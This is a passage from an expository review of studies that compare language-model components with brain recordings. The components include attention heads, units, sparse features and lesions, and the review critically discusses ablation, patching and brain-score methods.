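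The effect in the brain data is reliable but tiny. A correlation of 0.065 accounts for about 0.4% of a voxel's variance, and a random mixture of units does more than 80% as well. Naming one unit as the counterpart of a voxel would therefore mostly describe information spread through the whole layer. The matching units may not track anything specific to language, because in these recordings simple features such as sentence position, word rate and fixed word vectors account for most of what a language model predicts.

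The result is also hard for contravariance theory to explain, because the theory gives no reason for units in the residual stream to match. de Varda and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Adam might lead each unit in the stream to draw on only a few nonlinear units, and so to inherit their responses. Earlier work by Khosla and colleagues found that the original units in vision and hearing networks were much closer to the best possible rotation. The case for matching single units is therefore stronger for vision and hearing than for language.

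## Scoring attention heads and then removing them

A researcher can test a claim about a single component by scoring it on its own, then switching it off to see what the network does worse. Kumar and colleagues scored each of BERT's 144 attention heads using fMRI recordings of 63 people listening to stories.

Heads suit this purpose better than layers because a head's output contains only what that head brings in from other words. In the fMRI study, the heads' outputs and the layers' activity predicted responses in language areas about equally well, although the two were uncorrelated. Scores for the heads' outputs also varied more with depth, changing almost twice as much from one layer to the next as scores for the layers' accumulated activity.

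### How Kumar and colleagues scored one head

For each patch of cortex, the team fitted one encoding model to the outputs of all 144 heads together, with the nuisance variables alongside. To score a head, they kept its weights and discarded the rest:

full prediction: ŷ = Σ_h x_h · w_h

prediction from head h: ŷ_h = x_h · w_h

where x_h is the head's list of 64 numbers and w_h holds the fitted weights for that list. The head's brain score is the correlation between ŷ_h and the activity recorded during a held-out part of the story.

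This score doesn't measure what the head adds to the others. If two heads had identical outputs, ridge regression would give them identical weights, and each would score as high as the pair, because correlation ignores scale. But a researcher could drop either head and refit the model with almost no loss of predictive accuracy.

Each head also received a grammar score. This measured how well a classifier could use the head's 64 numbers to judge whether a 1.5-second stretch of the story contained a given relation, such as a direct object. Kumar and colleagues then correlated the grammar scores with the brain scores across the 144 heads, separately for each relation and brain region. They call a positive correlation "shared functional specialization."

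The correlations were relatively high for most relations in the angular gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus. In posterior temporal cortex, they appeared for direct objects, objects of prepositions, and clauses that complete a verb ("she said *that he left*"). In Broca's area, they appeared only for those clauses. Two medial prefrontal areas showed almost none, although the heads predicted both areas well, so those predictions must rest on something other than these relations, perhaps meaning. The correlations disappeared in an untrained BERT and when the team shuffled the output numbers among the heads of each layer.

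### Look-back distance and depth

To see how the heads' contributions varied over the cortex, the team measured the overall size of each head's weights in each of 192 language patches. Two underlying patterns, or principal components, accounted for 92% of the variance in these values.

The clearest gradient was in how far back in the story a head attended, which correlated at 0.65 with the head's position on the second component. Heads that attended further back had more weight in prefrontal and left anterior temporal areas, which fits earlier evidence that these areas combine information over longer stretches of a story. A quarter of the heads attended more than 30 words or word pieces back on average.

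The gradient by layer was weaker. Layer correlated at only 0.26 with the first component. Its strongest correlation was 0.45, with the ninth component. That component can account for at most about 0.4% of the variance, since the first nine together account for only 95%.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the fitted weights among the heads of each layer and repeated the analysis. The first two components then accounted for 17% of the variance, and the highest correlation with look-back distance fell to 0.26. Each shuffled "head" is a random sample of its layer, so shuffling averages out any differences between real heads. The control therefore shows that heads are meaningful units for predicting cortical activity.

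A correlation between heads' grammar scores and brain scores doesn't show that a head and a region do the same job. The heads that earlier research identified as grammatical specialists tend to be in middle layers and to attend only to words a short way back. A region that responds to any kind of relation between nearby words could therefore seem to match them. The pattern also depends on the network. In GPT-2, the correlations were higher, especially in Broca's area, but less specific to particular regions. Parra also scored individual heads, and those in GPT-type models tended to score higher than those in BERT-type models.

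Kumar and colleagues did not remove any heads. Their grammar score shows that an observer can decode a grammatical relation from a head's output, but it does not show that BERT uses that output to fill in missing words.

### Heads that change the answer

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes head ablation, the standard test of whether a model uses a head. Researchers remove a head, measure the change in performance, and infer how necessary the head was. A large model has thousands of heads, so they need a way to choose which ones to remove.

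Activation patching is one way. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, illustrate it with opposites. A clean prompt gives the examples hot → cold and big → small, then asks for the opposite of "clean". A corrupted prompt gives house → cold and eagle → small before the same question, so the model can't tell what it is supposed to do. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt but replaces one head's output with its average output on clean prompts. The head's effect is

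effect = P("dirty" | corrupted prompt, head restored) − P("dirty" | corrupted prompt)

The average of this over many prompts is the head's patching score. Most heads score close to zero. Researchers call the few with large effects function-vector heads because the sum of their outputs, the function vector, can make a model perform the task in another context.

Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads that represent a concept, such as "opposite", in the same way whatever the format of the question. They used similarity analysis, but compared each head with an ideal table instead of a brain's RDM. In that table, two prompts are alike if they involve the same concept, whether they are in English or French, open-ended or multiple-choice. They called the heads that best matched the table concept-vector heads.

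The two methods ranked different heads highest. In each of four models from the Llama and Qwen families, the two top-five lists had no heads in common, and the two top-20 lists had between zero and four in common.

The two groups also affected the models differently. In one test, the prompt mixed opposites with translations into French, and the last word was "salty". Without intervention, the largest Llama model favoured the French translation. Adding a function vector taken from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A function vector from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, the first character of an answer such as "(b)", but the concept vector from the same questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. Concept vectors had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the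 concept, so they seem able to strengthen a task already demonstrated in the prompt but not to start one.

Similarity analysis can therefore miss the heads that an answer depends on, even when the target table has no measurement noise. It is unlikely to find them more reliably when the target is a noisy table measured from a brain.

### Completing AAABAAA

The same three researchers and other colleagues then added brain data in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026). They scored attention heads against brain activity recorded during a task, removed the heads, and measured how well the model did on a version of that task.

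The task is to complete a sequence. People saw seven icons arranged in one of eight patterns and chose the eighth icon from four options. For the pattern AAABAAA, the answer is B. The language models received words instead of icons, so AAABAAA could become "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", with "risk" as the answer. Each prompt began with three solved examples of the same pattern with different words.

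The human data came from an earlier study that recruited 25 adults and recorded EEG and eye movements over 400 trials. Whenever a participant's gaze landed on an icon, the researchers took the next 600 milliseconds of EEG, averaged over 17 electrodes at the front of the head. Averaging over trials and participants gave one waveform per pattern. The correlation distances between these waveforms formed an RDM with 28 distinct values.

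Each head in each model received three scores:

| Score | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Brain | How well the head's RDM for the eight patterns correlates with the human RDM |
| Patching | How much restoring the head's output raises the probability of the right answer after part of every sequence has been scrambled |
| Concept | How consistently the head gives similar outputs for the same pattern in English words, German words or symbols, and in two answer formats |

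The models were 17 versions of Llama, Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their accuracy on the task ranged from 25% to 87.5%.

Brain scores were almost uncorrelated with patching scores, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.017 and did not exceed 0.08 in any model. By itself this is weak evidence, because most heads have patching scores near zero and their order is largely arbitrary. In Llama-3.1-70B, the model the team studied first, even two ways of computing the patching score agreed only moderately on the full ranking (0.60), although their top 20 heads had 19 in common.

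The correlation between brain and concept scores was higher on average (0.10) but inconsistent. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in every Qwen model that had been further trained to follow instructions.

### Removing heads in order

The ablation test doesn't depend on how the unimportant heads are ranked. Pinier and colleagues removed heads in order of score, highest first, by setting their outputs to zero, and measured accuracy as they removed more. They compared each result with the average for five random removals of the same size. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy beyond that from random removal, averaged over the 17 models. The last two rows are for two types of head that the team identified by what the heads attend to.

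| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest patching score | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Highest concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Most repetition-like | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Most novelty-like | 0.3 or less | – |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, about 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%. Removing heads chosen by brain score reduced accuracy about as much as removing heads at random.

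The 42.6 points partly reflect how the heads were selected. The patching score picks heads for their effect on the right answer, so removing them should hurt performance. The result shows that much of the model's performance on the task depends on a small set of heads, and that selecting heads by brain score mostly misses them.

The comparison with random removal is more informative about the brain score. Removing the heads with the highest brain scores first did more damage than removing heads at random in 15 of the 17 models, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed. This result is less negative than the paper's subtitle, "Not the ones that compute", suggests. A high brain score is some evidence that a head matters to the task, though much weaker evidence than a causal test provides.

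### Novelty heads and repetition heads

The team examined the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama-3.1-70B to find out what they were doing. They recorded how much weight each head gave to each of the seven sequence positions when the model was about to answer, then grouped heads with similar profiles. Nine heads gave extra weight to an element that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, and seven gave extra weight to repeated elements. The researchers call these novelty heads and repetition heads, and they note that the names describe where the heads attend, not what they compute. Similar novelty profiles appeared among the top heads of all 17 models, and similar repetition profiles in 13.

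Removing novelty heads affected accuracy surprisingly little. With 800 removed, Llama-3.1-70B still answered 63.5% of the items correctly, while removing 800 random heads usually brought its accuracy below 50%. Across models, removing the most novelty-like 30% of heads left accuracy about 14 points higher than random removal did. The results were similar on most of eight other tests, which included retrieving a fact from a text and working out what a pronoun refers to.

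Yet novelty heads tend to attend more to the icons that people look at longer. The researchers correlated the heads' profiles with the time participants spent looking at each icon, after subtracting the average for each position. The correlation for novelty heads was positive in all 17 models and averaged 0.37. For repetition heads, it was negative in all 17 and averaged −0.29.

This agreement is hard to interpret because in five of the eight patterns the element that occurs only once is also the answer. The correlation for novelty heads was 0.47 in those five patterns and 0.12 in the other three. The experiment can't distinguish whether people look at the B because it stands out or because they have worked out that it comes next. Function-vector heads also attended to the answer in those five patterns, and removing them from the model severely impaired its performance, so where a head attends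 doesn't show how much its removal would affect the model.

Pinier and colleagues suggest that novelty heads may be a by-product of training. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so it must attend to something even when its output hardly affects the answer. As they acknowledge, this doesn't explain why so many heads attend to the odd one out.

Novelty heads aren't especially brain-like. They made up 44% of the 20 most brain-aligned heads in an average model, but also 47% of all heads. Repetition heads were slightly more common among the brain-aligned heads than elsewhere (23% against 18%). Because novelty heads are simply a common type of head, we can learn little about brain alignment from the fact that removing them is harmless.

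The other complication is that the random sets in the main experiment matched the number of heads removed but not their layers. In a smaller experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, the team removed the 130 most repetition-like heads and, separately, 130 novelty heads from similar layers. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points without the repetition heads and by 15 points without the novelty heads, the reverse of the main result. Novelty heads in general may seem expendable partly because many are in layers where removing heads does less harm.

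After the team removed all 130 repetition heads, a classifier could still identify the pattern every time from the outputs of later concept heads. The removal therefore didn't impair the model by depriving those later heads of the information they needed to recognize the pattern.

### How much the brain side can bear

Seventeen models are a convincing sample of language models, but the team compared them all with the same 28 numbers from one group of people, so any noise that distorted the human RDM also distorted the ranking of heads in every model. If the 28 values were independent, a head with no real similarity to the brain would reach a correlation of 0.3 about 6% of the time, or about 300 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The values aren't independent, since each pattern contributes to seven of them, so chance matches are probably more common. If many of the heads listed as brain-aligned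 are chance matches, removing them all would do little damage, whether or not the real matches matter to the model.

The EEG signal may also reflect something other than reasoning. It begins when the eye lands on an icon, and the researchers note that it can reflect visual inspection, attention and the difficulty of the pattern. Using other electrodes, another time window or fMRI might identify different heads.

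The main worry on the network side is redundancy. Suppose the model needs a signal of strength 1 to answer correctly, and two heads each supply it. Removing either head alone doesn't change the answer, even though both produce the signal. Other components can also take over when one is missing, and Opiełka and colleagues mention such backup circuits as one possible explanation for their concept heads. Removing heads cumulatively helps with exact duplicates, because two heads with the same outputs have the same brain score and are removed together. It doesn't help if the backup has a different RDM and stays in place.

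But redundancy alone can't easily explain the difference between the rankings, because removing the function-vector heads from the same models, with the same backups, made performance collapse.

Other interventions have given results more favourable to brain alignment, including studies of units chosen with a language localizer and of models trained to be poor predictors of brain activity. Pinier and colleagues see no conflict, because those studies select components differently and measure different outcomes.

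### Does an unimportant head rule out an analogy?

A head could have an important counterpart in the brain even if the model answers just as well without it. Ruling this out would require knowing whether people need the process behind the frontal EEG signal to complete the sequence, which the experiment doesn't show. If that process only registers that an icon stands out, people might also solve the task without it. Similarly, the speedometer needles in two cars have the same role, even though each car drives as before when its needle is disconnected.

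An analogy fails on this point only if removal affects the two systems differently, and Pinier and colleagues measured its effect only in the models. Their results still count strongly against the version of the analogy in which the most brain-aligned heads work out the answer, as the frontal cortex is often assumed to do in people. A weaker version is compatible with the results: some heads and some brain processes pick out similar elements while reading a sequence. This version covers the input side of a functional role and perhaps part of the operation, but doesn't specify what later stages do with the result.

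Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a component that makes a model resemble people might matter more for the model's mistakes than for its right answers. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday problems. In one problem, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models often got it wrong. People averaged 71% correct across all problems. The model that best matched their pattern of errors averaged 61%, while the most accurate models, at around 90%, matched that pattern less well.

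Studdiford and Lupyan then searched the models for individual units that respond to a problem's specific content, such as which objects it mentions, and for units that respond to its abstract structure. They found both kinds. The models' answers became less like people's mainly when the researchers disrupted the content-sensitive units. These units might have looked less important if they had been ranked by their contribution to correct answers.

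The study has no brain data, so it can't show whether brain-aligned heads contribute to human-like errors. But the same measure would suit the sequence task. If removing brain-aligned heads changed which patterns a model gets wrong most often, so that they no longer matched the ones people find hard, the heads would have a human-like role even if overall accuracy barely changed.

### Smaller units: sparse features

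An attention head may do several things at once, and so may a unit. Researchers have therefore started to compare brains with features extracted by a sparse autoencoder. This is a small additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

f = max(0, W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

where x is the layer's activity, f holds the strength of every feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training minimizes

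‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. People can often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) applied a version of this method to one layer of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters. They used the layer's features to predict fMRI responses from eight people who heard each of 200 sentences three times. An average of 18 features per voxel, chosen from about 32,000, predicted the responses roughly as well as the layer's 2,304 original numbers.

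The encoding models also included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words in a sentence are. In voxels that earlier work had linked to processing difficulty, surprisal alone did as well as surprisal plus features. The same was true in the middle frontal gyrus, one of the regions where Kumar and colleagues found the strongest link with grammatical heads. Processing difficulty may therefore explain some of that link, though the two studies used different stimuli.

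Features helped more in voxels that respond to abstract or concrete meanings. Of 160 voxels that respond more to abstract sentences, 156 had a negative weight on a feature for places and scenes. Lepori and colleagues also found a group of voxels that earlier analyses had not explained. Features for people, emotions and pronouns predicted these voxels' responses. When the team searched for more voxels with the same profile, most lay in or near an area that other studies have linked to thinking about other people's minds.

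Labels like these make it easier to spot a nuisance variable. One of the two features that the encoding models chose most often responds only to the first word piece of a sentence. The researchers averaged each feature over the sentence, so a value of 10 on the first piece becomes 1 in a sentence of ten pieces and 0.5 in one of twenty. The averaged feature therefore measures sentence length in word pieces. Since all the sentences had the same number of words, length in pieces mostly reflects how many rare words the model split up. In an ordinary encoding model, this information would be hidden among the layer's other numbers.

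Individual sparse features don't yet clearly match particular brain regions. In Lepori and colleagues' data, the features chosen for a voxel in one language region predicted voxels in other language regions almost as well as voxels in the same one (0.50 against 0.51). The most general features, the first 128 (0.4% of the list), were chosen far more often than the rest.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, report more regional structure. They sorted GPT-2 XL's features into types with help from GPT-4 and human checkers, then used the features to predict the fMRI responses of eight people listening to stories. Features related to meaning reached a correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.304 for all features and 0.198 for an equal number of random ones. The team had predicted from earlier brain research which of five regions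 should respond most to each of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or location. Seven of the 25 combinations were significant, including six of the ten they had predicted. The regions included the angular gyrus and part of medial prefrontal cortex, which Lepori and colleagues left out of their analysis of the language network. This may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the meaning features with their average values. Explained variance for the brain predictions fell by 0.14, which is puzzling because the full model explained only 0.092. This could happen if the altered features made predictions worse than guessing the mean. The result was easier to interpret when the team refitted the regression, with the correlation falling from 0.304 to 0.194.

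Either way, this kind of removal tests which features the encoding model needs, not which ones GPT-2 XL needs to predict the next word. Lepori and colleagues deliberately set the second question aside because they wanted interpretable predictors of brain activity, whether or not the features had a causal role in the model. To claim that the "people" feature shares a role with the voxels it predicts, a researcher would have to delete the feature from Gemma's activity and check whether Gemma gets worse at tracking who did what.

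## Interventions on whole models and on brains

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the localizer used to find the brain's language areas to language models. They then removed the units it identified and measured what the models did worse.

### Language units in language models

The team gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. For every unit at the output of every layer, they computed

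t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/240 + s_N²/240)

where m_S and m_N are the unit's average activation for sentences and for non-words, and s_S and s_N are the standard deviations. The units with the highest t count as the model's language units. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in all, so its top 1% contains about 1,300.

Across ten models and three sets of language tests, removing the 0.125% of units chosen by the localizer lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 when the same number of units were removed at random. Removing the chosen units hurt the models' ability to judge whether a sentence is acceptable far more than their ability to judge whether a passage answers a question. With its top 1% of units removed, Llama 3.1 continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of", but with a random 1% removed, it still wrote "jumps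 over the lazy dog".

The language units also responded to new material much as the brain's language areas do. The units responded most to sentences, less to scrambled sentences and to nonsense with intact grammar, and least to scrambled nonsense. They also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then used the units to predict fMRI responses to sentences. Language units did better than random ones, but mainly when the encoding model used a very small share of the network. We would expect this if information useful for predicting brain responses is spread through the layers, because a large random sample would then capture most of it. Also, one of their two datasets was the passage data, in which simple features account for most of what GPT2-XL predicts.

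The localizer tests the input side of a functional role, and the ablation tests the effect of removal. The ablation result matches the brain only if the impairment is selective, as it is in people with lesions to the language network.

### Outliers and circuits

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer an alternative explanation for the damage. A few units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding their values can severely impair the model. Hanna et al. argue that a search for differences in activation will tend to find these outliers. Setting them to zero would then severely impair the model whether or not they are involved in language. Zero is also an abnormal value for most units, so later layers receive input unlike any they received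 in training.

The point about zeros is stronger than the point about selection. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 would multiply both the numerator and the denominator of t by 20, leaving t unchanged, so the localizer doesn't select a unit just because its activations are large. But it would still select an outlier that reliably responds more to sentences, and zeroing that unit would do far more damage than zeroing an ordinary one. Replacing activations with their averages, or comparing the language units with random units that have similarly large activations, would show how much of the damage comes from outliers.

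In their own experiment, Hanna and colleagues replaced activity with values from a different input instead of zeros. For each of ten tasks, they looked for a circuit, which is a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carry these replacement values. For example, the model receives "The keys on the cabinet" and should continue with "are", while the connections outside the circuit carry values from "The key on the cabinet". Five tasks tested linguistic form, such as subject-verb agreement, and the other five tested abilities such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box.

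The five models showed little sign of a unified language network, in which circuits for different form tasks should share many connections. The median overlap was 0.15 between circuits for two form tasks and 0.11 between circuits for a form task and one of the other tasks, where 1 would mean identical circuits. However, a circuit for one form task performed other form tasks better than it performed the remaining tasks, so there was some separation in what the circuits could do.

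### Social and mathematical units

Localizers worked less well outside language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialized units for social reasoning in only four of the ten models, and for demanding tasks such as arithmetic in only three. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) followed this up in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images.

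The social localizer compared ten stories about people with false beliefs to ten stories about photographs that no longer match reality. The mathematical localizer compared hard sums to easy ones. Removing the top 1% of units from either localizer did not harm the corresponding ability more than the controls did. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the *least* active units did the most damage. Removing units from the mathematical localizer impaired social reasoning more than removing units from the social localizer did.

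The contrasts may be the cause. A unit that the model needs for every sum will be active for both hard and easy sums, so subtracting one response from the other hides it. Ten stories per condition is also a small sample compared with 240 sentences.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead chose units by their estimated effect on the answer. They wrote pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each unit contributed to the difference in answers. They did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. To remove a task's most important 0.1% of units, they replaced each unit's activation with its value for the other problem in the pair.

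| Domain of the removed units | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

With their language units removed, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before. Without their units for physical reasoning, they wrote good sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This pattern is much closer to the selective damage seen in people with brain lesions. GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else but none between kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the divisions between kinds of reasoning in the other models.

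Some of Han and colleagues' tasks are close variants of each other, such as the same arithmetic in different formats, which raises the figures for damage within a domain. The results of the two circuit-style studies also conflict on how much language tasks have in common. This could be because Hanna and colleagues used models with only two to eight billion parameters, or because one study counted units and the other counted connections.

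At the level of whole domains, such as grammar or arithmetic, selective damage is better evidence for functional analogy than a brain score, because it tests what the parts are needed for. It does not show that the model and the brain carry out those tasks in the same way, since any system that used one set of parts for grammar and another for arithmetic would show the same pattern.

### Training a model to lose its alignment

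Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to remove brain alignment itself. They took small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama and trained them further on text that people had read in a scanner. Eight people had read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and six had read eleven stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. The training objective was

L = 0.1 L_text + 10 L_brain

where L_text is the error in predicting words and L_brain is the error of a linear readout that predicts fMRI activity in language regions from the network's activations. The readout learns to predict the brain as well as it can. A step called gradient reversal flips the sign of the correction that the readout passes back to the network, so the network learns to make the readout fail. It gradually loses whatever information the readout was using.

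For comparison, Merlin and Toneva applied the same procedure to a second copy of each model, but shuffled the order of the brain images. Shuffling breaks the link between text and brain activity, so this "brain-preserving" copy had nothing consistent to unlearn. They kept only pairs in which the misaligned model predicted brain activity significantly worse than the brain-preserving one, while both predicted words about equally well. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, data from six of the eight participants produced such pairs.

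Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. For each dataset, a classifier predicts a property from the model's activations, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence contains a negation. A model wins a dataset if its classifier does significantly better. They also trained "brain-tuned" models, using the same two goals without the reversal, so that alignment increased. The table gives the significance of the overall differences in win rate.

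| Model and text | Misaligned worse than brain-preserving | Brain-tuned better than brain-preserving | Brain-tuned better than the original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | No clear overall gain |
| BERT, *Moth* | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.05 |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | p = 0.055 | p < 0.001 | No clear overall gain |
| GPT-2, *Moth* | Inconsistent | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
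| Llama, *Harry Potter* | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Llama, *Moth* | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.01 |

The misaligned models did worse in most settings. The inconsistent result for GPT-2 came from the setting in which training had reduced alignment least. A win rate doesn't measure the size of an effect, because a narrow but reliable loss counts as much as a large one. The gap was widest for grammar and meaning, but no single area of language showed a significant difference in the average over all six settings.

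### Lost alignment or lost information?

Merlin and Toneva's experiment shows that the network lost something useful along with its brain alignment. They conclude that language models need this alignment to maintain their linguistic competence, but the result may have another explanation. The readout could use any property of the text that brain activity follows, so the network had to unlearn all of them. If these properties included what a sentence is about and how it is built, classifiers for meaning and grammar would detect less. Training the network against a handwritten list of the same properties would have had the same effect without any brain data.

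The shuffled control doesn't show whether the harm depends on the brain recordings in particular. It equalizes the training procedure, but only the misaligned model stood to lose linguistic information. A closer control would train a network against some other signal that varies with the text, and remove about as much information. If that did less harm, some of the harm to the misaligned model would be specific to the brain recordings.

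A brain score can depend on information as simple as word length. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes how language models trained only on text can predict activity in auditory cortex because longer written words usually have more sounds. When Toneva's group removed word-length information from the models, they could no longer predict this activity.

The experiment is also hard to interpret functionally, because BERT and GPT-2 are trained to predict words and the misaligned models still did this about as well as the controls. This was by design, and it was shown only on held-out parts of the same stories. The classifiers measure what information can be decoded from the activations, not whether the network uses it. The experiment is therefore evidence about the information in a layer, and only indirectly about the effect of removing it. It doesn't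 identify which component carried the information, what operation produced it or what used it next.

The brain-tuned models support the more practical claim that brain recordings contain information that can improve a language model. For this claim, the comparison with the original model matters most, because the brain-preserving copy spent part of its training on shuffled brain data. Tuning clearly helped in four of the six settings. Toneva reports that models tuned on recordings of people listening can also predict the brain responses of new people hearing new stories, and that they pick up features of speech beyond word length.

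Toneva wants to use networks tuned on brain data the way neuroscientists use mice or fruit flies, perturbing them and taking them apart to form hypotheses about people. This use is reasonable and doesn't require the network to be a finished model of the brain. But a tuned model's high score can't be evidence that learning language leads networks to brain-like solutions, because brain data helped set its weights.

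### Experts for different brain regions

A network's alignment can also be shifted without retraining the network. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned three language models into experts in six domains: sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract. They made each expert in two ways, either by adding an instruction to the input or by training small add-on sets of weights on text from the domain. They then tested whether the social expert, for example, was the best of the six at predicting activity in brain regions that earlier research had linked to social thought.

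For each region, they ranked the experts by how much better they predicted activity inside the region than outside it. Their main measure is

displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching experts

where 3.5 is the average rank expected by chance. In the best case, a Llama model with added instructions, every matching expert came first or second in its region, and the displacement was 1.56. Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and fMRI dataset, and significant in 12.

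Five sets of control models tested whether any change to a network would do the same.

| Control | What the researchers did |
| --- | --- |
| Random weights | Added untrained weights of the same overall size |
| Mixed data | Trained six copies on one mixture of all six domains |
| Arbitrary expertise | Told the model it was an expert in, for example, typewriter restoration |
| Style | Trained it on text in styles such as pirate English |
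| Keywords | Supplied a domain's vocabulary without an instruction |

In 14 of the 18 combinations, the real experts did better than 95% of the possible pairings of mixed-data copies with regions. The style models differed from one another almost four times as much as the experts did, but their differences didn't fall in the predicted regions. Keywords alone came closest to matching the experts, but the experts with instructions beat them in seven of nine comparisons.

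These controls are strong evidence that the content of the specialization matters, but the effect is small. Averaged over all 62 participants, a matching expert's correlation with activity in its region was only 0.0006 to 0.0014 higher than the other experts'. Turning Llama into experts barely changed its prediction accuracy over the whole brain, so an ordinary benchmark would not have detected the effect.

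The method changes which information is prominent in the network, and that change alone may explain the result. Before fitting their encoding models, Sourati and colleagues compressed each network's activity to the directions that account for 90% of its variation, and ridge regression then favours the larger of these. An instruction to focus on people could strengthen features that track the characters in a story, and those features would then contribute more to the prediction. Regions for social thought also respond to what characters do and think, so the score would rise. The researchers suggest that specialization amplifies structure already present in the model, which concerns the inputs to a functional role. The design does not test whether the social expert works out a character's intentions as a person does, or which of its components would do so.

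### Lesions in three languages

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, damaged language models and watched the brain score. They used six models and the *Little Prince* recordings of 112 English, Mandarin and French listeners. To find the weights that mattered for a language, they trained each model further on novels in that language and computed

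importance of weight i = |θ_i| × Σ_t |g_i,t|

where θ_i is the weight and g_i,t is the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight at training step t. A weight is important if it is large and the error is sensitive to it. Adding up its importance in the three languages identified a shared core. Other weights mattered much more for one language than for the other two.

Zeroing the top 1% of core weights reduced the correlation with brain activity by 60% on average and destroyed the models' language ability. In one Qwen model, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. That is worse than random guessing, which would give a perplexity equal to the size of the model's vocabulary.

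The damaged model could no longer use language at all, but it kept 40% of its brain-prediction score, probably for reasons similar to those that let untrained networks predict brain activity. The 60% loss is hard to interpret because the lesion damaged so much else, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the lower scores could reflect this general corruption. Their control lesion removed the same number of weights at random, but it didn't match the loss of ability. They suggest comparing lesions that harm language modelling equally while removing different weights.

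Lesions to language-specific weights did less damage and left the models largely working. In one Mistral model, lesions to English weights reduced the brain-prediction score most for English listeners, and the same pattern held for French and Mandarin. Lesions to English or French weights also affected scores for listeners of the other language more than scores for Mandarin listeners. Cui and colleagues infer that the brain, too, has a shared system with parts specialized for particular languages.

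The score alone doesn't support that inference. English listeners heard an English story, so the model had to process English text to predict their brain activity. Damaging its handling of English makes it describe the story less well, which worsens the prediction even if every brain treats all languages alike. Separating the two explanations requires people who hear more than one language, such as the bilinguals the researchers propose to study next. The lesions, which were made only to the model, do show that weights that help it predict French also help it predict the brain activity of people listening to French.

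### Pictures and sentences that drive the brain

Researchers can intervene on a healthy brain by choosing what a person or animal sees or hears. Grujičić and Illari's *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain* discusses a 2019 experiment in which Bashivan and colleagues did this in macaques. They first fitted an ordinary encoding model from an image-recognition network to recording sites in V4. They then used an algorithm to create pictures based on the model's predictions of how those sites would respond. Some pictures were meant to drive a site beyond its highest response to natural images. Others were meant to activate one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. When the monkeys saw the pictures, the neurons largely responded as intended.

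This is a harder test than predicting held-out photographs because the synthetic pictures look unlike the images used for fitting. A model that relied on properties that merely occur together in photographs would probably fail.

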